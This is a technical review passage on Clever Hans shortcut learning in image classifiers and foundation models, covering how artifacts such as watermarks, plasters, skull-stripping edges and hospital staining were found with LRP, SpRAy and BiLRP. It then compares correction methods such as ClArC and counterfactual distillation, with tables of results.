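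Anders and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by τ for the network VGG-16, then looked for artifacts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. In the top group, τ was a good guide to which classes had a suspicious cue. In the other two groups it was little better than chance, partly because such cues were rare there. Some appeared even among the lowest-scoring classes, so a low τ does not rule them out. Anders and colleagues also point out that they relied on their own judgement to decide what counted as an artifact.

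### What turned up in ImageNet

The classes "laptop" and "mountain bike" contained artifacts that nobody had planted. "Laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. They showed the same computer-generated laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with different designs printed on it. In "mountain bike", the most separate cluster contained pictures with a grey border and a watermark.

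The class "swimming trunks" was harder to interpret. The researchers clustered the relevance of neurons inside the network as well as that of pixels, because a deeper layer may represent a complicated cue more consistently. The clusters separated best at an intermediate layer, but the two most distinctive ones contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinctive of the 32 clusters had an unwanted cue, men's bare upper bodies, so the most distinctive cluster is not always the suspicious one.

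The team ran an intervention test on six artifacts, extracting each one from an affected picture and adding it to every validation image in a set of 100 classes. A network that relies on the artifact should then mislabel images of other things. The table gives the results for a VGG-16 network that they had trained a little further on those classes.

| Class | Artifact | Effect on accuracy when added to every image |
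|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | A recurring pattern of puzzle-piece outlines | Collapse |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Clear drop |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin | Small drop |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Little change |
| Carton and many other classes | A small watermark at the bottom right | Little change |
| Garbage truck | A watermark at the bottom left | Little change |

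Covering part of a picture can lower accuracy even if the network never learned to use the artifact. The team had a control for this, a network retrained with the artifact spread across classes so that it no longer indicated any one of them. That network recovered to about 50 percent accuracy on the pictures with jigsaw outlines, so much of the original collapse came from reliance on the outlines. Some of the rest may have happened because the outlines hid parts of the pictures. It's also debatable whether the outlines are an artifact, since they distinguish a jigsaw puzzle from an ordinary picture. The problem must be that the class repeats one particular pattern of outlines.

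The researchers were surprised that adding the garbage truck watermark to pictures of other classes hardly affected accuracy, since the watermark had high relevance and its pictures formed a distinct cluster. This may be because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest. A watermark could raise the score for "garbage truck" in a picture of a dog without lifting it above the score for "dog". It might still help the network recognize a truck in an unclear picture. The small watermark at the bottom right may have had little effect because cropping during training probably removed it from many pictures.

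Some artifacts, such as a mannequin's head, vary too much for one pasted copy to represent them well, so the team also added artifacts to the network's internal activations. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures with and without the artifact, and used the direction that best separated them as the network's representation of the artifact. Adding the mannequin direction at an intermediate layer lowered the average output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the output for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, with each picture's outputs scaled so that the largest in absolute value is 1.

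These figures exaggerate the mannequin's effect. LRP heatmaps of the linear classifier at that layer highlighted the stoles as well as the heads, so the researchers had partly added the garment itself. At a deeper layer, the heatmaps highlighted almost only the heads.

### Plasters beside moles, and collars below faces

Anders and colleagues also studied two datasets whose artifacts they already knew about. They do not report that SpRAy discovered these artifacts, so the two cases show more about how the models behave than about whether SpRAy can find new artifacts.

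The ISIC 2019 collection contains photographs of skin lesions. Some show a colourful plaster next to the lesion, and all of those belong to the largest class, melanocytic nevus, a harmless mole. A model that learned to associate plasters with harmless moles could miss a cancer with a plaster beside it. The team trained VGG-16 on these photographs and reached 82.15 percent accuracy on a held-out tenth of the images.

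They then added the plaster direction deep inside the network. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while that of a mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Heatmaps of the direction at this layer matched the plasters closely, which makes the result more convincing than the one for mannequins. But the researchers got it by altering activations, mostly on training images, so it doesn't measure how often a real plaster would change a diagnosis.

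In the Adience collection of face photographs, shirt collars are common in pictures labelled male and rare in those labelled female. An earlier study with LRP had already exposed some of the collection's biases. VGG-16 predicted the label with 94.02 percent accuracy. When the team added the collar direction, the average probability of "male" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. This direction was less pure, because it also responded to uncovered ears, which many of the same pictures show. The network clearly uses something that accompanies collars, but the test doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the collar.

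Later medical work suggests that such problems aren't limited to VGG-16. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) report finding both planted and real artifacts in four medical datasets, in experiments with VGG-16, the deeper network ResNet-50 and vision transformers.

### Brain scans without the skull

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* describes a cue that came from preparing the images, much like the padding around the aeroplanes. Skull-stripping removes everything outside the brain from a scan, and it is routine in many studies of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers suspected that it might introduce a cue, a sharp edge where the brain now meets empty space.

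They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matched for age and sex. All came from ADNI, a large American research collection, and no person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers trained the same small three-dimensional network separately on whole-head scans, skull-stripped scans, and versions of each in pure black and white. They made these versions by turning every point above a chosen brightness white and the rest black. This keeps the shapes but removes the contrast between grey and white matter, which also changes in Alzheimer's disease.

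The table shows average accuracy in percent, including a test on scans from two Austrian studies that played no part in training.

| Images used | ADNI test scans | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Whole head, black and white, middle threshold | 72.7 | 51.9 |
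| Whole head, black and white, high threshold | 78.0 | 69.5 |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on the ADNI scans by about ten points, and then removing nearly all the texture lowered it by at most a few points. LRP heatmaps for the skull-stripped models showed relevance mainly along the boundary of the brain, and they looked similar whether or not the scans still had their shades of grey. The researchers concluded that the network was using the brain's volume and outline and very little of its texture.

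SpRAy contributed less than the averaged heatmaps and the comparison between models. For the ordinary skull-stripped model, the heatmap clusters did not correspond to patients and controls. They corresponded only for the whole-head model with the high threshold, where one cluster also had relevance on the skull, although Alzheimer's disease affects the brain.

It is debatable whether this is a Clever Hans predictor. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a sign of it, so the outline is much better evidence than a source tag. The researchers accept that volume is a well-established feature, but object that preprocessing made it so prominent that the network learned little else.

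The Austrian scans lend this objection some support, because skull-stripping lost almost all of its advantage on them. The researchers found that skull-stripping had shifted measured brain volumes differently in the two collections, even with the same software settings. That difference would make a model that depends on volume less accurate. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the whole-head model with the middle threshold also fell to near chance. The Austrian patients and controls also came from separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

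The researchers trained a new network for each type of image, so they compared what different networks could learn. They did not run an intervention test like the one used on the horse photographs. To test the edge directly, they could have softened or moved it in the input to a single trained network.

### Explaining why two images count as similar

In all these cases, people had labelled the training images. Many current systems instead start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, often without task-specific labels. Developers then adapt it to many uses. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) examined several such models and some detectors of faulty products. The set-ups and results described below are from the preprint where these experiments first appeared, *The Clever Hans Effect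 in Unsupervised Learning* (2024).

A model of this kind has no "horse" score for LRP to divide. It turns an image x into a long list of numbers, Φ(x), called its representation. Two images count as similar if their lists match, which one can measure by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the products:

similarity(x, x′) = Φ₁(x) × Φ₁(x′) + Φ₂(x) × Φ₂(x′) + …

Kauffmann and colleagues explained this quantity with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that gives relevance to pairs of pixels, one from each image. It runs ordinary LRP on every number in the representation, for both images. If pixel i of the first image has relevance R(i,k) for the k-th number, and pixel i′ of the second has relevance R′(i′,k), then the pair receives

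relevance(i, i′) = sum over k of R(i,k) × R′(i′,k)

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for printed text and one for cloudy patches in the lungs. The first X-ray has values of 3 and 1 and the second has 2 and 1, so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If each number depends only on the matching region of the image, the text in the two X-rays has a joint relevance of 6 and the lungs have a joint relevance of 1, so most of the similarity comes from text. If only one X-ray contained text, that text would add nothing to the similarity.

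Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, taking one pixel from each image. The team therefore added up the relevance over larger patches and drew lines connecting the pairs of patches that contributed most.

### Printed text on X-rays and logos on trucks

The team's medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images. They simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few scans of infected patients. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a newer GitHub collection, 342 of them COVID-positive. They then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of these scans.

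The classifier scored 88.6 percent on the test set, with both labels weighted equally. It got every scan from the older collection right, but on the GitHub scans it scored only 75.2 percent and wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative cases. In the two pairs of COVID-positive scans that the preprint shows, BiLRP traced the similarity to printed annotations on both pictures.

If negative scans from GitHub have similar annotations, those would explain the false alarms. But other differences between the two collections could produce the same pattern, and comparing the groups doesn't show which one is responsible. The 40 percent also comes from only 25 negative scans, ten of which were misclassified. Erasing the annotations from the scans would be a more direct test.

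The evidence on everyday photographs is stronger. The team compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by recognising altered versions of the same picture, and with an ordinary supervised network. They trained classifiers on top of each model for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet. For a pair of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity depended on a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the trucks. For fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people in the pictures and barely to the fish.

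To test the logo's effect, the researchers added it to every truck picture, so that it no longer indicated any one class. For fish, they kept only pictures containing people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on every picture | Fish: original | Fish: only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
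| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo test is an intervention, and only CLIP lost much accuracy in it, as the heatmaps had suggested. The researchers then switched off the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0 percent, which is good evidence that text detectors caused the loss. The supervised network's small drop also fits with the garbage truck watermark's small effect on VGG-16.

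The fish test selects pictures instead of editing them, so pictures with people may simply be harder because the fish is smaller or partly hidden. The supervised network's drop of 2.0 points gives an idea of how much this matters. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR lost 3.6, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain their drops. CLIP's drop of 2.7 points is too close to the supervised network's to tell.

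Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these faults come less from the data than from the way the models learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins must recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to do so. CLIP must match pictures to captions, so names, logos and faces are useful to it. This is plausible and would explain why different models had different faults on the same pictures. But CLIP also learned from a different kind of data, captioned pictures from the internet, so the effects of its training method and its data are hard to separate.

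### Explaining why an object looks faulty

Factories use anomaly detectors to spot defective products. Defects are rare and varied, so developers usually train these detectors only on pictures of good products. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple one that they call D2Neighbors. It compares a new picture x with every training picture u(j) by adding up the squared differences between their pixels:

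d(j) = sum over pixels i of [x(i) − u(i,j)]²

The anomaly score s is a soft minimum of these distances, so it depends mostly on the training pictures closest to x. A high score means that even those pictures differ a lot from x.

LRP divides this score in two steps. It first shares s among the training pictures, giving most to the nearest ones:

R(j) = s × exp(−γ d(j)) / sum of exp(−γ d) over all training pictures

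The constant γ controls how strongly the nearest pictures dominate. LRP then divides each R(j) among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences, so a pixel that differs twice as much gets four times the relevance.

A scratch should get most of the relevance because its pixels differ most, but small differences over a large area can also add up. If a scratch changes 10 pixels by 0.5 each, it adds 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to the distance. Faint noise that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.05 each adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 as well, so the noise would get half the relevance.

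The heatmaps similarly showed much of the relevance on the real defects but a noticeable part on irrelevant background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the team added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, the fine variations between neighbouring pixels.

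They tested this on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs, using five categories on which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They had originally shrunk the photographs with a crude method that leaves jagged fine detail. For the test, they switched to a better method that smooths it. With this change, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

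Variants of the detector behaved as expected from the scratch example. If the distance adds up plain differences instead of squares, the scratch counts for 5 and the noise for 50, and that version's score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, the noise almost disappears from the sum, and the score fell less, from 0.91 to 0.83. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a pre-trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the pictures before detection largely solved the problem, with scores of 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore after the change.

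Changing the resizing method is an intervention, and the results leave little doubt that the detectors were sensitive to fine detail. It is less certain that fine detail was a Clever Hans cue. The researchers write that smoothing lowered every picture's anomaly score. If the noise had been adding a similar amount to the scores of good and defective products, it was not a sign of defects, and much of the drop in performance came from a threshold that was now too high. Resetting the threshold on a few new pictures would show how much of the drop it caused.

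*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared relevance with outlines of the actual defects and found that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, and that these reasons differed between detectors. Combining the detectors reduced the problem.

### How a pre-trained model passes on its fault

Developers often leave a foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its representations, as Kauffmann and colleagues did. The classifier's only input is the representation, not the image itself. If the representation has strong signals for people and almost none for fish, even a weak link between people and one kind of fish in the training data will help the classifier label the training images. Classifiers that other developers build on the same model for different tasks start with the same imbalance.

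The two developers may never find out that they share a problem, because they have different tasks and test images, and each may get a good score. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that the fault can spread to every specialised model built on the same foundation model. The experiments with trucks, fish and X-rays show how that could happen, although they covered only three tasks and included no products in use.

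Each developer could correct their own classifier, but would have to repeat the work for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore prefer to repair the foundation model itself. This can be slow, because such models are expensive to retrain and new versions appear only at intervals. But a single BiLRP analysis can reveal a problem to all the developers at once, since it doesn't require their labels or any record of where the images came from.

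### Pathology models that encode the hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Hospitals prepare and stain the tissue differently and use different scanners, which leaves traces in the digital images. Pathology foundation models learn from large numbers of these images, and the traces can end up in their representations.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured how strongly models' representations of tissue reflect the medical centre it came from. For each piece of tissue, it compared how much cancer type and medical centre influenced which 50 others had the most similar representations. The centre mattered at least as much as the cancer type in all of the ten models tested except Virchow2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, summarises this work and reports that the centre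 could be predicted with 93 to 99 percent accuracy from the representations of all but one model.

Newer models still have this problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found robustness deficits in all 20 models they evaluated, though some were much better than others. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and adjusting the representations afterwards reduced the errors between centres but did not eliminate them. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) introduced another measure, which ranked 20 models in much the same order on three benchmarks.

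These studies compared representations directly rather than relying on LRP or SpRAy. They could do this because researchers already suspected that the medical centre was influencing the models and had records of which centre each image came from. Staining also affects the whole image, so a heatmap might have no particular spot to highlight.

A representation can encode which hospital a sample came from without any diagnosis depending on that information. The danger arises when the hospital also predicts the label, for instance because a specialist clinic supplied most of the cancer samples. The 2025 study of ten models traced classification errors to tissue of the wrong type from the same centre, and Kömen and colleagues found that representations with poor robustness can lead to major diagnostic errors.

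Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, selected tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection so that hospital and cancer were correlated to a degree they chose. The differences in staining and scanning were real, so they didn't have to invent an artifact. In a separate case they did plant one, pasting a copyright tag onto photographs of faces and making it more or less visible depending on whether the person was smiling. The tag is easier to see and remove, but the Camelyon17 images are closer to what a hospital would face.

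## Can a discovered shortcut be removed from a model?

The simplest remedy is to delete every training image that contains the artifact and retrain the model. A classifier trained without source tags cannot learn to associate them with horses. Anders and colleagues point out that the deleted images also contain valid evidence, so deleting them is a serious loss when data are scarce, and that retraining a large network from scratch can take a great deal of computation. For the VOC horses, deletion would remove about a fifth of the photographs in the class.

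Developers can instead edit the images so that the artifact appears in every class or in none. Adding it is usually easier than removing it, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath. But neither works well for artifacts that vary from image to image, such as a mannequin's head.

### Removing a direction from a hidden layer

Class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, makes the correction inside the network. It uses the artifact directions described earlier, which separate a hidden layer's activations for pictures with the artifact from those for pictures without it. The projective version then removes this direction from every image:

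h(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Here a is the list of activations for one image, v is the artifact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of a over clean images from the affected class. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The term in brackets is the image's distance from the clean average along the artifact's direction, and the formula subtracts this distance.

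Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to horse shape and one that responds to the tag. Untagged horses average (3, 0), and a tagged horse gives (3, 4). If v is (0, 1), the formula turns the tagged horse into (3, 0) and leaves an untagged cat at (0, 0).

If the tagged photographs used to estimate v also happened to show the animals more clearly, v could come out as (0.6, 0.8). The tagged horse would then become (1.08, 1.44), losing almost two thirds of its shape signal and keeping a third of the tag. The untagged cat would also become (1.08, 1.44), so the later layers could no longer distinguish the two pictures.

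Projection is harmless only if v is at right angles to the valid features. Delzer and Bender warn that this condition may not hold when data are scarce or when the network mixes several features in the same neurons. Projection also treats all classes alike, so removing water as a questionable cue for boats would also remove it for lakes, where it is a good cue.

Augmentative ClArC uses the same formula, but z is the average over images that contain the artifact. This gives every image the artifact, and further training then teaches the later layers that it carries no information. A later variant, right-reason ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty during further training:

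total loss = classification loss + λ × (slope of the output along v)²

The slope measures how much the output changes with a small step in the artifact's direction, and λ sets how strong the penalty on that change is. Developers can restrict the penalty to particular classes, which avoids the problem with boats and lakes.

Only the projective version works without further training. According to Anders and colleagues, this means the network cannot learn better features, so projection alone will not make it generalise better. They recommend projection mainly for a fairer estimate of how well a model performs without the artifact.

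### What the first tests of ClArC showed

After further training with Augmentative ClArC, which spread the colour across all classes, the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones, at about 99 percent. On ImageNet, the same method clearly helped with the jigsaw outlines and the Chinese characters on cartons, but made little difference for artifacts that had barely affected the network.

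The tests of projection are harder to interpret. Anders and colleagues added an artifact's direction to the activations, then checked whether projection restored the original output. For the mannequin heads it nearly did, raising the average output for the correct class from 0.48 to 0.87. But projection removes the same direction the researchers had just added, so it should succeed whatever that direction represents.

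In the skin-lesion network, for example, the direction estimated at the input layer did not represent plasters, since adding it made the network less likely to report a harmless mole. Projecting that direction out still raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. Heatmaps of real pictures provide better evidence. They show that projection deep in the network reduced the relevance of the plasters and increased that of the moles.

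Projection was meant to stop the network from labelling women as men because of their collars, but it lowered overall accuracy on the face photographs. It corrected 8.4 percent of the network's mistakes on men and 3.1 percent of those on women. It also turned 0.4 percent of the correct answers for men and 0.9 percent of those for women into errors. If the network's error rate of about 6 percent applied to both sexes, projection gained five right answers and lost four per 1,000 men, and gained two and lost eight per 1,000 women. The researchers had estimated the direction from pictures of men only, and in some pictures of women it responded to long hair or a necklace.

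Accuracy can fall even when a correction works. If the test images share the artifact, a network that stops using it loses a cue that was helping it on the test. Anders and colleagues note that this makes successful unlearning hard to distinguish from confusing the network.

### Correcting a plant-disease classifier through its explanations

Schramowski and colleagues had an expert mark the parts of a picture that a network should ignore. They photographed small discs of sugar-beet leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs were healthy and others came from plants infected with a leaf-spot fungus, though only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. One network learned from ordinary colour photographs and another from hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, some invisible to people.

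The hyperspectral network reached 99 percent accuracy, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. The team clustered the network's heatmaps, much as in SpRAy, and found two strategies. For healthy discs the relevance was on the leaf, but for infected ones it was on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected discs reflected light differently.

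A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team outlined the leaf in each image and retrained the networks with a penalty for any sensitivity to pixels outside the outline. They call the general approach explanatory interactive learning. In principle, an expert reviews explanations one at a time during training, but the team simulated this review by applying the outlines to all the training images.

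After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted the leaf and often the spots themselves, and its accuracy fell to 95 percent. To test whether the corrected network did better than the original without the cue, the team replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value. When that value was the average of the non-leaf regions, the original network scored 81 percent and the corrected one 87 percent. When it was the average of the whole image, the original fell to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and the corrected one scored 82 percent.

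This is good evidence that the correction reduced the network's dependence on the agar. Some dependence probably remained, because a network that ignored the background entirely would have stayed at 95 percent. The colour network was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell only from 89 to 87 percent, but no setting of the penalty stopped it from using the background. The researchers suggest that it had less useful information about the leaf, since much of that information lies outside the visible range.

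They also retrained their VOC classifier with a penalty on the region of the source tag. The horse heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent. Some loss was to be expected because the test photographs still contained tags. Without a test on edited photographs, it is unclear how much of the loss came from damage to valid features.

These penalties act on the explanation, and Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a network's heatmaps can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. A clean heatmap is thus weaker evidence that a network has been corrected than the test with replaced backgrounds. Schramowski and colleagues also tried changing the training data. On clothing pictures with a misleading patch in one corner, a network scored 48 percent once the patch no longer matched the label. Adding one copy of each training picture with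 a random patch raised this to 82 percent, and adding three raised it to 85 percent.

### Asking an expert to judge altered images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation also adds images to the training data, but it chooses them based on the model's mistakes. A counterfactual is an image altered just enough to change the model's answer. Bender and colleagues make these with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and show each one beside the original to a teacher, who judges whether the thing the model is meant to recognise has really changed.

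Suppose a model treats a bold watermark as a sign of a smile. When asked for a smiling version of a serious face, the generator may only darken the watermark. The teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" because the person is still serious. The picture is then added to the training data, which lacked serious faces with bold watermarks. After many such additions, the watermark no longer predicts the label, and further training pushes the model to use the mouth instead.

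The teacher only has to recognise a smile, without knowing about the watermark, and nobody has to label which images contain it. Delzer and Bender say the method can work even if the training data contain no serious faces with bold watermarks, whereas the other methods they tested need at least a few examples that break the pattern. But a person may have to judge thousands of images, so for large experiments Bender and colleagues replace the person with an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the misleading correlation.

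### Five corrections on nine small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under conditions meant to resemble medicine, where data are scarce and a misleading cue may accompany nearly every example. They used five image collections, each with two classes and one cue:

- Squares contains artificial pictures in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the cue.
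- Smiling contains faces with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person smiles.
- Blond contains faces labelled by hair colour, with the person's sex as the cue.
- Camelyon17 contains healthy and cancerous tissue, with the hospital's staining as the cue.
- Follicles contains ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the cue.

Two classes and two values of the cue make four groups. For every collection except Follicles, the researchers made two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98 percent of images, leaving two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, the two cue values were equally common in one class, while a single value appeared in 98 percent of the other class, leaving one rare group. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept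 its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

The uncorrected networks' validation scores were misleadingly high. On symmetric Squares, the network scored 97.5 percent in validation but 51.1 percent on test data with equal numbers from each group, and 1.8 percent in its worst group. It classified images almost entirely by their background, so it was nearly always right in the two common groups and nearly always wrong in the two rare ones. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network scored 99 percent in validation and 55.3 percent on balanced test data.

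The researchers then applied projective and right-reason ClArC, counterfactual distillation, and two methods that do not use explanations, deep feature reweighting and group DRO. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with larger errors. All except counterfactual distillation require labels showing which images contain the cue, so the researchers ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy.

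The table gives average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in the four groups) in percent. In cells with two numbers, the first is for true labels and the second is for SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Right-reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
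| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
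| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

With true labels, nearly every correction method raised the score. The average over the nine versions rose from 64.7 percent to 84.1 percent with counterfactual distillation, 78.9 with right-reason ClArC, 75.2 with projective ClArC, 71.3 with Group DRO, and 68.8 with deep feature reweighting.

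The comparison favours counterfactual distillation because its teacher was an oracle trained on balanced data, which the other methods never had. A human expert might judge less reliably. Bender also helped to develop the method. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it works best on images held back from the original training. Here it had to reuse 32 images that the network mostly classified perfectly already, so there was little error left to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, it came second.

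Worst-group accuracy, the score in whichever group the model handles worst, is less encouraging. The next table gives it in the same format.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Right-reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 / 75.2 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 4.8 / 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 / 73.8 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 50.0 / 45.2 |
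| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 / 12.6 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 34.1 / 18.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 60.5 / 57.5 |
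| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 70.8 / 66.7 |

Even counterfactual distillation left accuracy below 70 percent for at least one group in six of the nine versions, on tasks where guessing gives 50 percent. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the method did not improve average accuracy and reduced accuracy for the worst group. The researchers could not determine why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether an altered tissue image was realistic or what its correct label should be.

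### How good were the SpRAy labels?

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of Blond, on symmetric Camelyon17 and on asymmetric Smiling. (The study's text names symmetric Smiling as the one left out, but its tables and its later discussion of that version show that this is a slip.)

On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were wrong for only about three of 1,000 images. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of serious faces with bold watermarks belonged there. Across the five usable versions, replacing true labels with SpRAy labels lowered average group accuracy by a mean of 3.9 points for deep feature reweighting, 3.4 for right-reason ClArC, 3.2 for projective ClArC and 0.8 for Group DRO. Accuracy on the worst group could fall further. On asymmetric Camelyon17, three of the four methods raised the average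 slightly but left the worst group below its uncorrected score.

These labels also took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same results.

In some of the failures, SpRAy may have found additional shortcuts. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in Blond it often grouped them by background colour. The researchers had no true labels for either feature and did not investigate them further.

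### Choosing a model with two images per group

Most of these methods require choosing settings, such as which layer to correct or how strong to make a penalty. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy in validation. When a rare group has only two validation images, classifying one of them differently changes that average by 12.5 points.

With only two validation images from a rare group, a long search can end, by luck, with a model that has hardly improved. A model that recognises only 10 percent of the group has a 1 in 100 chance of getting both images right. Among 100 such models, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent if their results are independent.

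Something like this seems to have happened to right-reason ClArC on symmetric Smiling. With SpRAy labels, the selected model scored 57.0 percent on the test data, although another of the 20 best candidates would have roughly matched the 68.7 percent reached with true labels. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, validation scores were almost useless for choosing between candidates, and the selected model did worse than the uncorrected network. Group DRO's results were probably steadier because it had only one important setting to tune.

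Counterfactual distillation avoids this problem by using feedback accuracy, the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If a model still relies on the watermark, its altered images will keep showing serious faces with darker watermarks, and its feedback accuracy will stay low. Instead of a balanced validation set, the measure requires a reliable teacher and realistic images, and at least one of these may have been missing on asymmetric Camelyon17.

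### How far can a corrected model be trusted?

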